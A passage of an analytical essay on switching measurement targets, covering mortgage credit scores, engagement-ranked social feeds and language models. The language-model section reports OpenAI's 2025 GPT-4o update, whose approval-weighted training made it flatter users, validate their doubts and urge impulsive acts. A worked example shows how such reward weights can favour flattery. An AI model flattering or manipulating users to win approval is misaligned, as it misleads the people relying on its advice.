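In 2018 Congress required FHFA to set up a process for approving other scores. The agency issued a rule in 2019, invited applications in 2020 and approved two new models in October 2022. FHFA (2022) expected the change to take several years and planned to require both scores on every loan.

That plan required everyone to prepare for two new scores. HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast* reports that objections from the industry and members of Congress delayed the start from early 2024 to late 2025. In January 2025 FHFA postponed it again without setting a new date.

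Missing data was part of the problem. In July 2024 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScores for tens of millions of their old loans, so that investors could compare the scores with how borrowers had repaid. FICO did not agree to release the equivalent data for 10T until December 2025. That agreement removed a major obstacle, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement* (2025). By then, FHFA had decided to go ahead with VantageScore.

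In July 2025 the agency announced that lenders could choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore for each loan, provided they used the same model for every borrower on that loan. The whole industry no longer had to switch at once, because lenders that weren't ready to adopt VantageScore could keep using Classic FICO.

Letting lenders choose between the scores also avoided creating obvious losers. FICO calculated that 33 percent of 4.7 million first-time buyers would have fallen into a worse price band under VantageScore. FICO had an interest in finding such buyers, but any two scores will disagree about some borrowers, and those whose scores fell would have had good reason to object to a compulsory switch. Under the optional system, their lenders could keep using Classic FICO.

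The limited rollout began with 21 approved lenders, according to MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*, and later expanded to 50. On September 4, 2026, FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, ordered the two companies to accept VantageScore from every lender. *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (Liezel Once, 2026) reports that FICO's shares fell by about 20 percent that day, which suggests that investors had valued its position highly. The bureaus own VantageScore, but their shares fell too, probably because Pulte also said he might let lenders buy reports from two bureaus instead of three.

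### How many lenders have switched

The available figures count different things.

| Period in 2026 | VantageScore's share | What the figure counts | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to August | Over 9% | Mortgages the two companies packaged into securities | VantageScore |
| August 14 | Over 30% at each | Loans delivered by United Wholesale Mortgage and by Rocket | KBW, an investment bank |
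| September | 5% | Mortgages packaged into securities | VantageScore |
| September | 37% | Applications in Fannie Mae's software that included a VantageScore | Fannie Mae |
| October | Over 20% | Mortgages packaged into securities | VantageScore |

The KBW figure, from *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag* (Finkelstein, 2026), shows how much of the early growth came from two very large lenders. The Fannie Mae figure, from *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026), overstates the use of VantageScore because an application can include a score that the lender does not use for pricing. Pennymac, another large lender, requires both scores on the VantageScore loans it buys from smaller lenders. The bureaus also said they would give a VantageScore free to any lender that bought a FICO score.

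*VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that VantageScore's share rose from 5 to over 20 percent. The dollar figures support this. VantageScore loans grew from $3.5 billion to $9.56 billion while the whole market shrank by 29 percent, which would raise a 5 percent share to about 19 percent.

But September may have been unusually low, since the share had been over 9 percent in the months before. The fees could explain the dip. During the rollout, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. In September Pulte announced that both scores would use one price grid, without the deduction, for loans settled or issued from October 1. A lender with a VantageScore loan in late September therefore had a reason to delay it for a few days. If many did, October's figure includes some of September's loans, and a few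 more months of data will show the trend more clearly.

Some lenders do not want to switch from FICO to VantageScore. Melissa Cohn of William Raveis Mortgage, who has worked in the industry for 44 years, said her firm would not use VantageScore "until we're forced to use it" (Liezel Once, 2026, *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*). She considers FICO more conservative and worries that VantageScore can score people with only a month of credit history. Her firm's caution would make sense even if VantageScore were slightly better, since the firm knows what results to expect from FICO and can still sell loans scored with it.

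### Choosing the higher score

A lender that can choose a score for each loan has a reason to choose the higher one. Desmond Smith of United Wholesale Mortgage gave the example of a borrower with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708 (Liezel Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). Using the higher score moves that borrower up three bands on the common price grid and can save them thousands of dollars.

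Schnare (2018) warned FHFA that letting lenders choose which credit score to use would cause a "race to the bottom". Before the 2008 crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities could take them to whichever rating agency gave the best rating, and Schnare expected lenders to choose credit scores the same way.

Choosing the higher score causes a problem even if both scores are equally good. Suppose there are 100 safe borrowers, of whom 4 will default, and 100 risky ones, of whom 12 will. Each score puts 80 percent of the safe borrowers in the upper band and wrongly puts 20 percent of the risky ones there. The two scores' errors are independent. Lenders pay a fee of $1,000 for a loan in the upper band and $3,000 for one in the lower.

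| | One score | Higher of two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in upper band | 100 | 132 |
| Default rate in upper band | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Loans in lower band | 100 | 68 |
| Default rate in lower band | 10.4% | 11.5% |
| Total defaults | 16 | 16 |
| Total fees | $400,000 | $336,000 |

When borrowers have two chances to reach the upper band, 36 of the risky ones do so instead of 20. Default rates rise in both bands because the borrowers who move up are riskier than those already in the upper band but safer than those who stay in the lower one. No borrower has become more likely to default, so Fannie Mae takes the same risk but collects 16 percent less.

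Glowacki and colleagues found the same pattern in real loans. They gave each mortgage the higher of its Classic FICO score and its VantageScore. The average score rose from 755 under Classic FICO to 775, and default rates within each score band rose by about 30 percent. For example, the band from 680 to 699 held about 3 million loans with a default rate of 7.1 percent. About 1.8 million of them, with a default rate of 5.5 percent, moved up, and about 600,000 riskier loans moved in from below. These shifts raised the band's default rate to 9.5 percent.

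They also cite an estimate by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that the choice would reduce the two companies' fee income by 10 to 13 percent. Their paper names no sponsor, but two of its authors later wrote a report that FICO commissioned. FICO's *Statement on FHFA's Interim Lender Choice Policy, announced Tuesday July 15th* makes the same objection. But the result doesn't depend on trusting either source, because the data are public and the arithmetic would work for any two scores that disagree.

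The 30 percent figure is based on the assumption that every lender obtains both scores and always uses the higher one, which is not yet happening. About 35 percent of the loans in the study would have moved to a better band. If today's borrowers are similar and lenders used VantageScore whenever it reduced the fee, its share should be around a third, but in October it was a little over 20 percent. The study also covers no loans made before 2013, so it cannot show what would happen in a crash like 2008's.

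VantageScore's *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* replies that letting lenders choose is a deliberate policy to encourage competition, and that nobody meant the models to produce identical scores. That is true, but it does not answer the objection about fees. Hollier and Ivey (2026) report in *Short Takes* that Pulte also dismissed the concern in April 2026. FHFA had promised to reduce the risk where appropriate, yet the common grid removed the 20-point deduction, which had made VantageScore less attractive to lenders seeking a lower fee.

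Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could recover the money by raising their fees, by 19 percent in the example. A lender that used only one score would then pay 19 percent more in fees for the same borrowers, so it would have to start comparing scores too. Part of what borrowers now save is a transfer from the two companies, so that part is not a gain for the market as a whole. VantageScore estimated that full adoption of its model would save nearly $1 billion in the first year, but researchers at the American Enterprise Institute expect costs to rise, according to National Mortgage News' *FHFA VantageScore savings sized up, FICO expands in mortgage*.

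FHFA's original plan would have prevented this, because lenders would have had to submit both new scores. It would also have given the two companies more information. Milliman found that borrowers with a high VantageScore but a low Classic FICO score default more often than those who score highly on both. The plan would have measured risk better, but it never started, and it required everyone to change at the same time.

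### Whether the newer scores are better

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from companies that sell credit scores. VantageScore claimed that its model identified 13.3 percent more defaults than Classic FICO. The American Enterprise Institute found that this advantage "largely disappears" after correcting the comparison, and a VantageScore spokesperson called the institute's conclusions false, according to National Mortgage Professional's *‘Great Credit Score War’ Heats Up*. A report that FICO commissioned from Milliman in 2026 found that FICO 10T predicted best on every measure, while VantageScore announced an analysis in which its model outperformed both of FICO's.

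VantageScore seems to predict defaults only slightly better than Classic FICO. An article defending the score in National Mortgage News reports that the tenth of loans VantageScore ranked riskiest contained 32.9 percent of defaults, compared with 32 percent for Classic FICO's riskiest tenth. The 2025 Milliman study also found similar default rates under the two scores in most bands below 760.

*From Scores to Signals*, a Prosperity Now report that VantageScore distributes, shows a larger difference. Among Freddie Mac's borrowers during the pandemic, the riskiest tenth defaulted 19.6 times as often as the safest tenth when ranked by VantageScore, and 13.9 times as often when ranked by Classic FICO. These ratios are sensitive to small changes in the safest tenth's default rate. If 10 percent of the riskiest tenth default, a drop in the safest tenth's rate from 0.72 to 0.51 percent raises the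 ratio from 13.9 to 19.6.

Another weakness of all these comparisons of old mortgages is that lenders had already used Classic FICO to decide whom to accept. Borrowers with low scores usually needed some other strength to get a loan, such as a large deposit, so they defaulted less often than others with the same score would have. This makes Classic FICO look less accurate than it is. The data also exclude everyone whom lenders rejected because of their Classic FICO scores, including people they would have accepted using a newer score. Despite these problems, regulators can compare credit scores far better than anyone can compare nuclear reactors, because they can recalculate scores on old loans.

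Academic research independent of both companies suggests a much better score may be possible. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with their own machine-learning model of consumer default. They found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores, and that their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the gap in mortgage approvals for disadvantaged groups by about half. If so, the single-score rule may have done more harm by discouraging better models than by keeping out VantageScore. Developers had little reason to invest in a mortgage score that the main buyers would not accept.

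### Displacement or a second supplier

Lenders still used Classic FICO for nearly 80 percent of the mortgages packaged into securities in October 2026. So far FHFA has added VantageScore alongside Classic FICO rather than replacing it, much as governments have layered new pensions on old ones.

That may change. On November 24, 2026, FHFA published a schedule for FICO 10T, with a pilot in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028 and full adoption in September 2028, when it plans to retire Classic FICO (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). An end date helped to move users off LIBOR, but FHFA describes these dates as targets, and lenders have seen it miss earlier ones. The industry also has to update its underwriting software, delivery systems, price grids and insurance requirements again before the switch.

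FICO could keep its market even if Classic FICO is retired. It sells the old score and 10T together for $10 to lenders and brokers in one of its programmes, so many of its customers will already have the new score when they need it. Lenders like Cohn's, which will not leave Classic FICO until they must, could move to 10T without changing supplier. Competition may still limit FICO's prices, since lenders will have an approved alternative for the first time.

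Both scores will also continue to depend on the same three bureaus, which own VantageScore and supply the data for FICO's scores. FHFA still requires reports from all three, and brokers said in January 2026 that a set cost more than $200, far more than the score itself. Laurie Goodman of the Urban Institute had urged the agency to encourage competition among companies that supply data, such as rent and phone payment records, as well as among those that turn it into scores. Allowing lenders to use two bureaus would reduce the cost of each application, but the same three companies would still control the files.

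## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Unlike American mortgage lenders, which had to wait for a regulator before they could use a different credit score, a social media company can change the measure it uses to rank its feed at any time, because it owns the software and has promised nobody a particular ranking. YouTube and Facebook have both done so, but each replaced one measure of engagement (actions such as clicking, watching, commenting and sharing) with another. Their advertising revenue depends on engagement.

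### How a feed ranks posts

The software behind a feed predicts how likely a user is to make each of several responses to each available post, such as liking it or commenting on it. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. The weights therefore define the target that the feed is ranked by, and the company's engineers can edit them.

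*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the point system that Facebook introduced in 2018. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Suppose a feed uses these weights, without the multipliers, to rank three posts for one user. The percentages are the predicted chances of each response, and the scores are in points per 100 views.

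| Post | Like | Angry reaction | Comment | Score if "angry" earns 5 | Score if "angry" earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 40% | 0% | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| Local news report | 20% | 4% | 2.5% | 115 | 95 |
| Political attack | 5% | 20% | 1% | 135 | 35 |

When an angry reaction is worth 5 points, the feed ranks the political attack first and the friend's photo last. Reducing that value to zero reverses the order, even though the posts and the predictions stay the same.

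People respond most to the posts they see first. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed that recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that a post's position strongly affected how often users liked or reposted it. If a company learns from these responses without correcting for position, a post that happened to start near the top will look more popular than it is.

### YouTube's move from views to watch time

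In 2011, when Cristos Goodrow had just taken over search and recommendations at YouTube, its engineers were using machine learning to maximize clicks, according to Business Insider's interview with him. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. They would then try more videos, and the system counted every click as a success.

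YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced that recommendations would depend more on how long people watched. It warned creators that videos would lose views if people soon stopped watching them. On March 15, the day of the change, views across the site fell by about 20 percent.

What happened to total viewing time is less clear. YouTube said it rose immediately, but Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that it had fallen, even though average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. A rise of that size would not make up for 20 percent fewer views, but the two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same period. YouTube had the full records, but also a reason to present the change as a success. It later said watch time had grown 50 percent a year since 2012.

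Some creators had relied on the old metric for their income. Business Insider reports that one told Goodrow he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Others tried to guess what the new system would favor, and made their videos either shorter, so that more viewers would reach the end, or longer, to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither change would help in itself, because it was trying to lengthen the whole viewing session, not the time spent on one video. It also gave creators new reports on time watched, and later in 2012 it extended the target to search results.

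People outside YouTube still counted views. Facebook, by then a rival in video, reported about 4 billion views a day, counting a view after three seconds. It also began letting advertisers pay only when somebody watched for at least ten seconds. Goodrow seemed frustrated that journalists still compared the two companies by views, which YouTube had stopped trying to increase.

The creators who lost money could not block the change, whereas a single bondholder could sometimes stop others from replacing LIBOR in a bond. The change was also in YouTube's financial interest, since people who watch longer see more advertisements.

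Fortune (2019) reports that critics inside and outside YouTube blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. By then YouTube had rebuilt its business around watch time, and it used such metrics to decide how to pay staff and design software. It was looking for a way to measure "quality watch time" as well.

YouTube now describes a measure called valued watchtime, the time people spend watching videos that they rate four or five stars out of five in surveys. If two people each watch a video for 20 minutes, and one gives it five stars and the other gives it two stars, watch time is 40 minutes and valued watchtime is 20. Most viewers never fill in a survey, so a model predicts their ratings. Clicks, watch time, shares and likes still affect the ranking.

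### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing, which research suggested was worse for people's well-being. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz obtained show that the change was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave.

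The new target, called meaningful social interactions, was the points system described above. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries to help set the weights, according to KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. This supported the multipliers for close friends more than it supported making a comment worth 30 likes.

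Time spent on Facebook fell. Tests in August 2018 showed that comments were declining more slowly and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. But many users told Facebook that summer that their feeds had got worse, and its data scientists concluded that heavily weighting reshares was amplifying angry posts.

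Publishers had relied on Facebook to send them readers. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell from the previous six months by 13 percent at BuzzFeed, 46 percent at Breitbart and 53 percent at Topix, a site known for local forums. Some of the decline may have had other causes, but Facebook had warned publishers to expect losses. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

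Political parties also adapted to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 percent negative as a result. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties were describing their own behaviour and had reason to blame Facebook for it, but researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

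Facebook reversed parts of the change over the next few years. In spring 2020 it reduced a boost for posts likely to spread through chains of reshares, but only for political and health information and in a few countries. Staff proposed doing the same everywhere. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who presented the idea, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the company's abbreviation for the target). In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

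Facebook also cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, after amplifying it for three years. An employee had warned early on that a weight of five might favour controversial posts. Facebook's data scientists found that after the cut, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

Other corrections failed because they were too small to offset the highest scores. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as harmful, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

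Facebook's engineers could therefore edit any weight, and often did. But edits that lowered the total were hard to make, because managers used that same total to decide whether to correct its flaws.

### What people say they want to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a selection based on what users said they wanted to see. Researchers asked each user about roughly twenty tweets, scored a tweet 1 if the user wanted to see it, 0 if they were indifferent and –1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those ranked highest for engagement, and were less partisan and less hostile toward political opponents.

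In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged a news feed themselves. Their feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. They were also about as politically diverse as the engagement feed, which is some evidence against the fear that people would choose only views they share.

Both studies reordered a small, fixed set of posts, so they cannot show how long anyone would have kept scrolling. The companies' own results suggest that the effect on time spent depends on the change. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. But in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote a 2018 internal presentation in which an employee wrote that usage "immediately drops" wherever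 Facebook turns ranking off altogether. The employee also said that people prefer ranked feeds to chronological ones, so part of the lost time was probably time that users valued.

A company can therefore remove some of the worst ranking weights without losing anything, but it could lose a lot by giving up engagement as its target.

### Why revenue keeps the target in place

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 26 percent from a year earlier (Meta, 2026). For years it has warned investors that lower engagement could significantly harm its revenue. If a change to the feed made users happier but cut the time they spend on it by 1 percent, and revenue fell in proportion, Meta would lose about $646 million a quarter, or $2.6 billion a year. Meta can measure that loss in an experiment within weeks, but it might take years to find out whether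 happier users stay longer.

At a trial in February 2026, Zuckerberg defended the use of time spent as a metric, calling it a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable. The plaintiff's lawyer showed the jury internal "milestones" in which daily use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026, the Daily Journal reports. Zuckerberg disputed that these reflected an effort to maximize scrolling. He had earlier told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent.

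This differs from the lock-in of LIBOR, whose users kept it partly because everyone else did. Meta could change its ranking weights without persuading anyone else or replacing any equipment. It keeps engagement as a target because engagement is profitable, and it would still have that reason if every technical obstacle disappeared.

### Why users stay

Users could push a company to change by leaving, but many of them depend on each other's presence. In a study of American students published in the American Economic Review in December 2025, Bursztyn and colleagues estimated the monetary value of this dependence for TikTok and Instagram. The amounts are averages for four weeks away from the app.

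| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted if the other participating students were also leaving | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for all participating students, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| What non-users would pay for the users to leave | $65 | $39 |

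The main sample had 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each chose repeatedly between keeping the account and giving it up for some amount of money, until the researchers had narrowed the person's price to a $20 range. A computer then drew the actual offer at random. Students had reason to answer honestly, because asking for more than the app was worth to them could only make them miss an offer they would have wanted to accept.

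For the question about everyone leaving, the researchers instead said that they might let one randomly chosen student decide for all the participants at a university. Students who preferred that everyone leave were then offered money to keep things as they were. A student who turned down $20 counted as willing to pay at least $20 for everyone to leave.

Users varied widely around these averages. The median TikTok user would have paid $10 for everyone to leave, while the median Instagram user would have wanted $10 in compensation. Users of map apps such as Google Maps answered the same questions and on average placed a large positive value on having them, so the method does not make every app look like a trap.

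The study has weaknesses besides its self-selected sample. The mass departure never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Instagram participants put the chance of that at about 45 percent, so some may not have taken the question seriously. Answers also changed with the wording. Among TikTok users, 60 percent would have paid for the four-week break, but only 33 percent said they would rather live in a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 46 percent would have paid for the break and 57 percent preferred a world without the app. The share of users caught in the trap is therefore uncertain, but on either question at least 33 percent of each app's users wanted it gone.

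One student may watch TikTok for an hour a day because they love it, and another may watch for an hour only for fear of missing out, which was the most common reason users gave for staying on an app they would rather did not exist. Zuckerberg's proxy, time spent, is the same for both, so an owner who relies on it cannot tell users who value the app from users who are stuck on it.

### Courts and regulators

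Courts and American states have begun to put pressure on the companies that own the feeds. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and awarded $6 million, according to Scientific American. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people hooked, as Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) reports.

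The proposed judgment, which needed a court's approval, would also limit teenagers to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and normally shut them out from midnight to 6 a.m. (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Meta would have to hide like counts and offer teenagers a feed without personalized ranking. Only a parent could lift the daily limit (Zahn, Katersky and colleagues, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case*, 2026).

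The limits on teenagers' use may matter more than the money. Patton (2026), in *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, reports a third-quarter charge of $9.89 billion, which was about two weeks of Meta's revenue but three-quarters of its operating profit for the quarter. Paying for past conduct does not make further scrolling any less profitable. But once a teenager has used the day's two hours, Meta cannot gain more of that teenager's time until the next day, however good its ranking is.

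Meta (2026) says the measures will be fully effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too, because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Meta has an interest in its rivals facing the same restrictions. But if it is right about teenagers, the owners too have a coordination problem, because a company that acts alone loses revenue and does little good for its users.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. It is unclear how many people choose it. A person who chooses it changes only their own feed, and the company keeps most of its reason to maximize engagement.

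The European Commission's recent cases have concerned the main feed instead. In February 2026 it raised concerns about TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalized recommendations, and in July about its protection of minors. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that in November the Commission found TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which somebody who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Isola thinks the reasoning also applies to other large platforms with similar feeds. All three sets of findings were preliminary, so they do not by themselves oblige TikTok to change its ranking.

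## Language models: what is easy to change and what is not

Language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A model's developer controls what it trains the model to do, much as Facebook controls the weights that rank its feed. But a working system also includes the particular chips the model runs on, the supplier that sells access to it, and the work customers have arranged around it. The table lists these parts roughly from easiest to hardest to replace.

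| Part of the system | Main obstacles to replacing it | Who can decide to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | Sunk investment in the latest training | The developer |
| Model | Users' complementary investments, such as habits and attachment | The developer, or anyone running a downloaded copy |
| Supplier | Complementary investments, such as stored conversations | Each customer |
| Workflows and staff habits | Complementary investments, and coordination among staff | Each customer |
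| Chips and their software | Complementary investments, sunk investment and network effects | Chip buyers, if another maker can supply enough |
| Contracts and rules | Coordination problems | All the parties, or a regulator |

### A flattering update

Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text and then adjust it by reinforcement learning. In this later stage, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weighted signals are a measured proxy for the helpfulness the developer wants.

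In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, using an extra signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

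Suppose a user asks about putting their savings into a weak business idea. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on expected user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6, as it does whenever the main signal's weight is below 62.5 percent. Approval ratings can therefore be useful in small amounts but harmful in larger ones.

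OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before the release. The results of its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used in training, so an answer that won approval by flattering the user could count as a success both times. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

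OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also started adding tests for flattery to its release checks, and said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

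OpenAI could revert the update easily because there was hardly any lock-in. The company needed nobody else's agreement, still had the older version, and lost only the work it had put into the update. Users had only a few days to get used to the new version. A subtler fault might have taken months to notice, and by then many people could have come to rely on the faulty model.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

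Withdrawing the whole model was much harder. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Most users lost access to GPT-4o immediately. Users protested on social media under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, after complaints from paying customers.

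Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, about 13 percent expressed dependence on it as a working tool, and some expressed both. One user described GPT-4o as "my partner in my creative business" and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Others had spent a long time learning its quirks and developing prompts (written instructions) that suited it.

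Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only about 2 percent of all the posts Wu could interpret mainly discussed alternatives or how to switch to them. The posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts, and those in Wu's came from 6,270. Both studies describe the protesters rather than ChatGPT's users in general, because the people who used the hashtag mostly already wanted to keep the model.

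The protesters' skills and prompts were complementary investments that were worth less with any other model. Emotional attachment also discourages switching, but a better product may not overcome it. One user told OpenAI that they did not care whether the new model was smarter. Network effects mattered little, because GPT-4o was just as useful to one person after others had stopped using it.

As other users left, GPT-4o did become less worthwhile for OpenAI to keep. If maintaining an old model costs $10 million a year regardless of how many people use it, the cost per user is $1 with 10 million users and $100 with 100,000. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

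That percentage probably understates how many people wanted to use GPT-4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI had restored it for paying users. Wu notes that the company could also move a sensitive conversation to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Wu found more posts around the final retirement than at any other time in the study, but OpenAI went ahead with it. This time OpenAI had given about two weeks' notice. It had also used the earlier complaints to adjust the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These controls work a little like a gateway, because they let people keep some of what they liked about the old model while using a new one.

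Resistance therefore delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal by about six months but did not prevent it. GPT-5.1, one of the improved replacements, did not last long either. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that tuning a model to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, a training target that a developer could change in a few days might produce a model that is much harder to withdraw. GPT-4o's users were attached to it, and their protest won them more time with it. But studies of their posts cannot show whether training the model for users' approval caused the attachment.

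### Changing supplier

A customer who dislikes one supplier can choose from many others. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over three years, the number of developers that offered the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight. A model usually stays the best at its price for only a few months.

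Network effects protect leading language models less than they protect leading social media platforms, as INET's *Neural Network Effects* argued using evidence from October 2024. People can switch chatbots without losing a way to reach their friends. A popular model may still gain an advantage if its developer uses data from its users to improve it and the improved version attracts more users. The article also predicted that some people would stay with a model simply because they were used to it.

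Competition has helped to bring prices down quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, by about 66 percent a quarter. Two years later, they fall by 32 percent a quarter.

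The OECD's price index for language models, which also adjusts for quality, fell much more slowly, by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. The results differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, and a customer gets that full saving only by switching to a cheaper model whenever one appears.

Low prices are good evidence that suppliers cannot exploit their customers much, but they also reduce what a customer can save by switching. Suppose a company asks a million questions a year, and testing a new supplier's model would cost it $20,000. At 30 cents a question, the company spends $300,000 a year, and a rival at half the price would save it $150,000, far more than the cost of testing. At 0.04 cents a question, it spends $400, and the same discount would save only $200, so it would need another reason to switch, such as better answers.

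Many companies' bills will not shrink like this, because they are giving AI more to do. The OECD points out that agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, process far more text per task than chatbots. So the total cost can rise even as the price per unit of text falls.

Customers can also download some models and run them on their own computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the most advanced models by a year or less. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it after its developer stops supporting it, which GPT-4o's users could not do. The OECD says open models reduce dependence on a few suppliers, but warns that tools built around a popular open model can create another kind of dependence.

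Stored conversations, by contrast, make switching harder over time, because each one adds to the user's complementary investment. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) gives the example of an AI financial adviser that draws on years of conversations to remind a client of past regrets about impulsive spending. A new adviser would not have this record, and the client could not reconstruct it from memory.

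Dorri and Zwick develop this as a theory and do not measure how many people stay with a supplier because of it. They propose giving users the same access to the records that the company has. If users could also transfer those records to a rival in a usable form, the transfer would serve as a gateway and remove most of this obstacle.

### Workflows and staff habits

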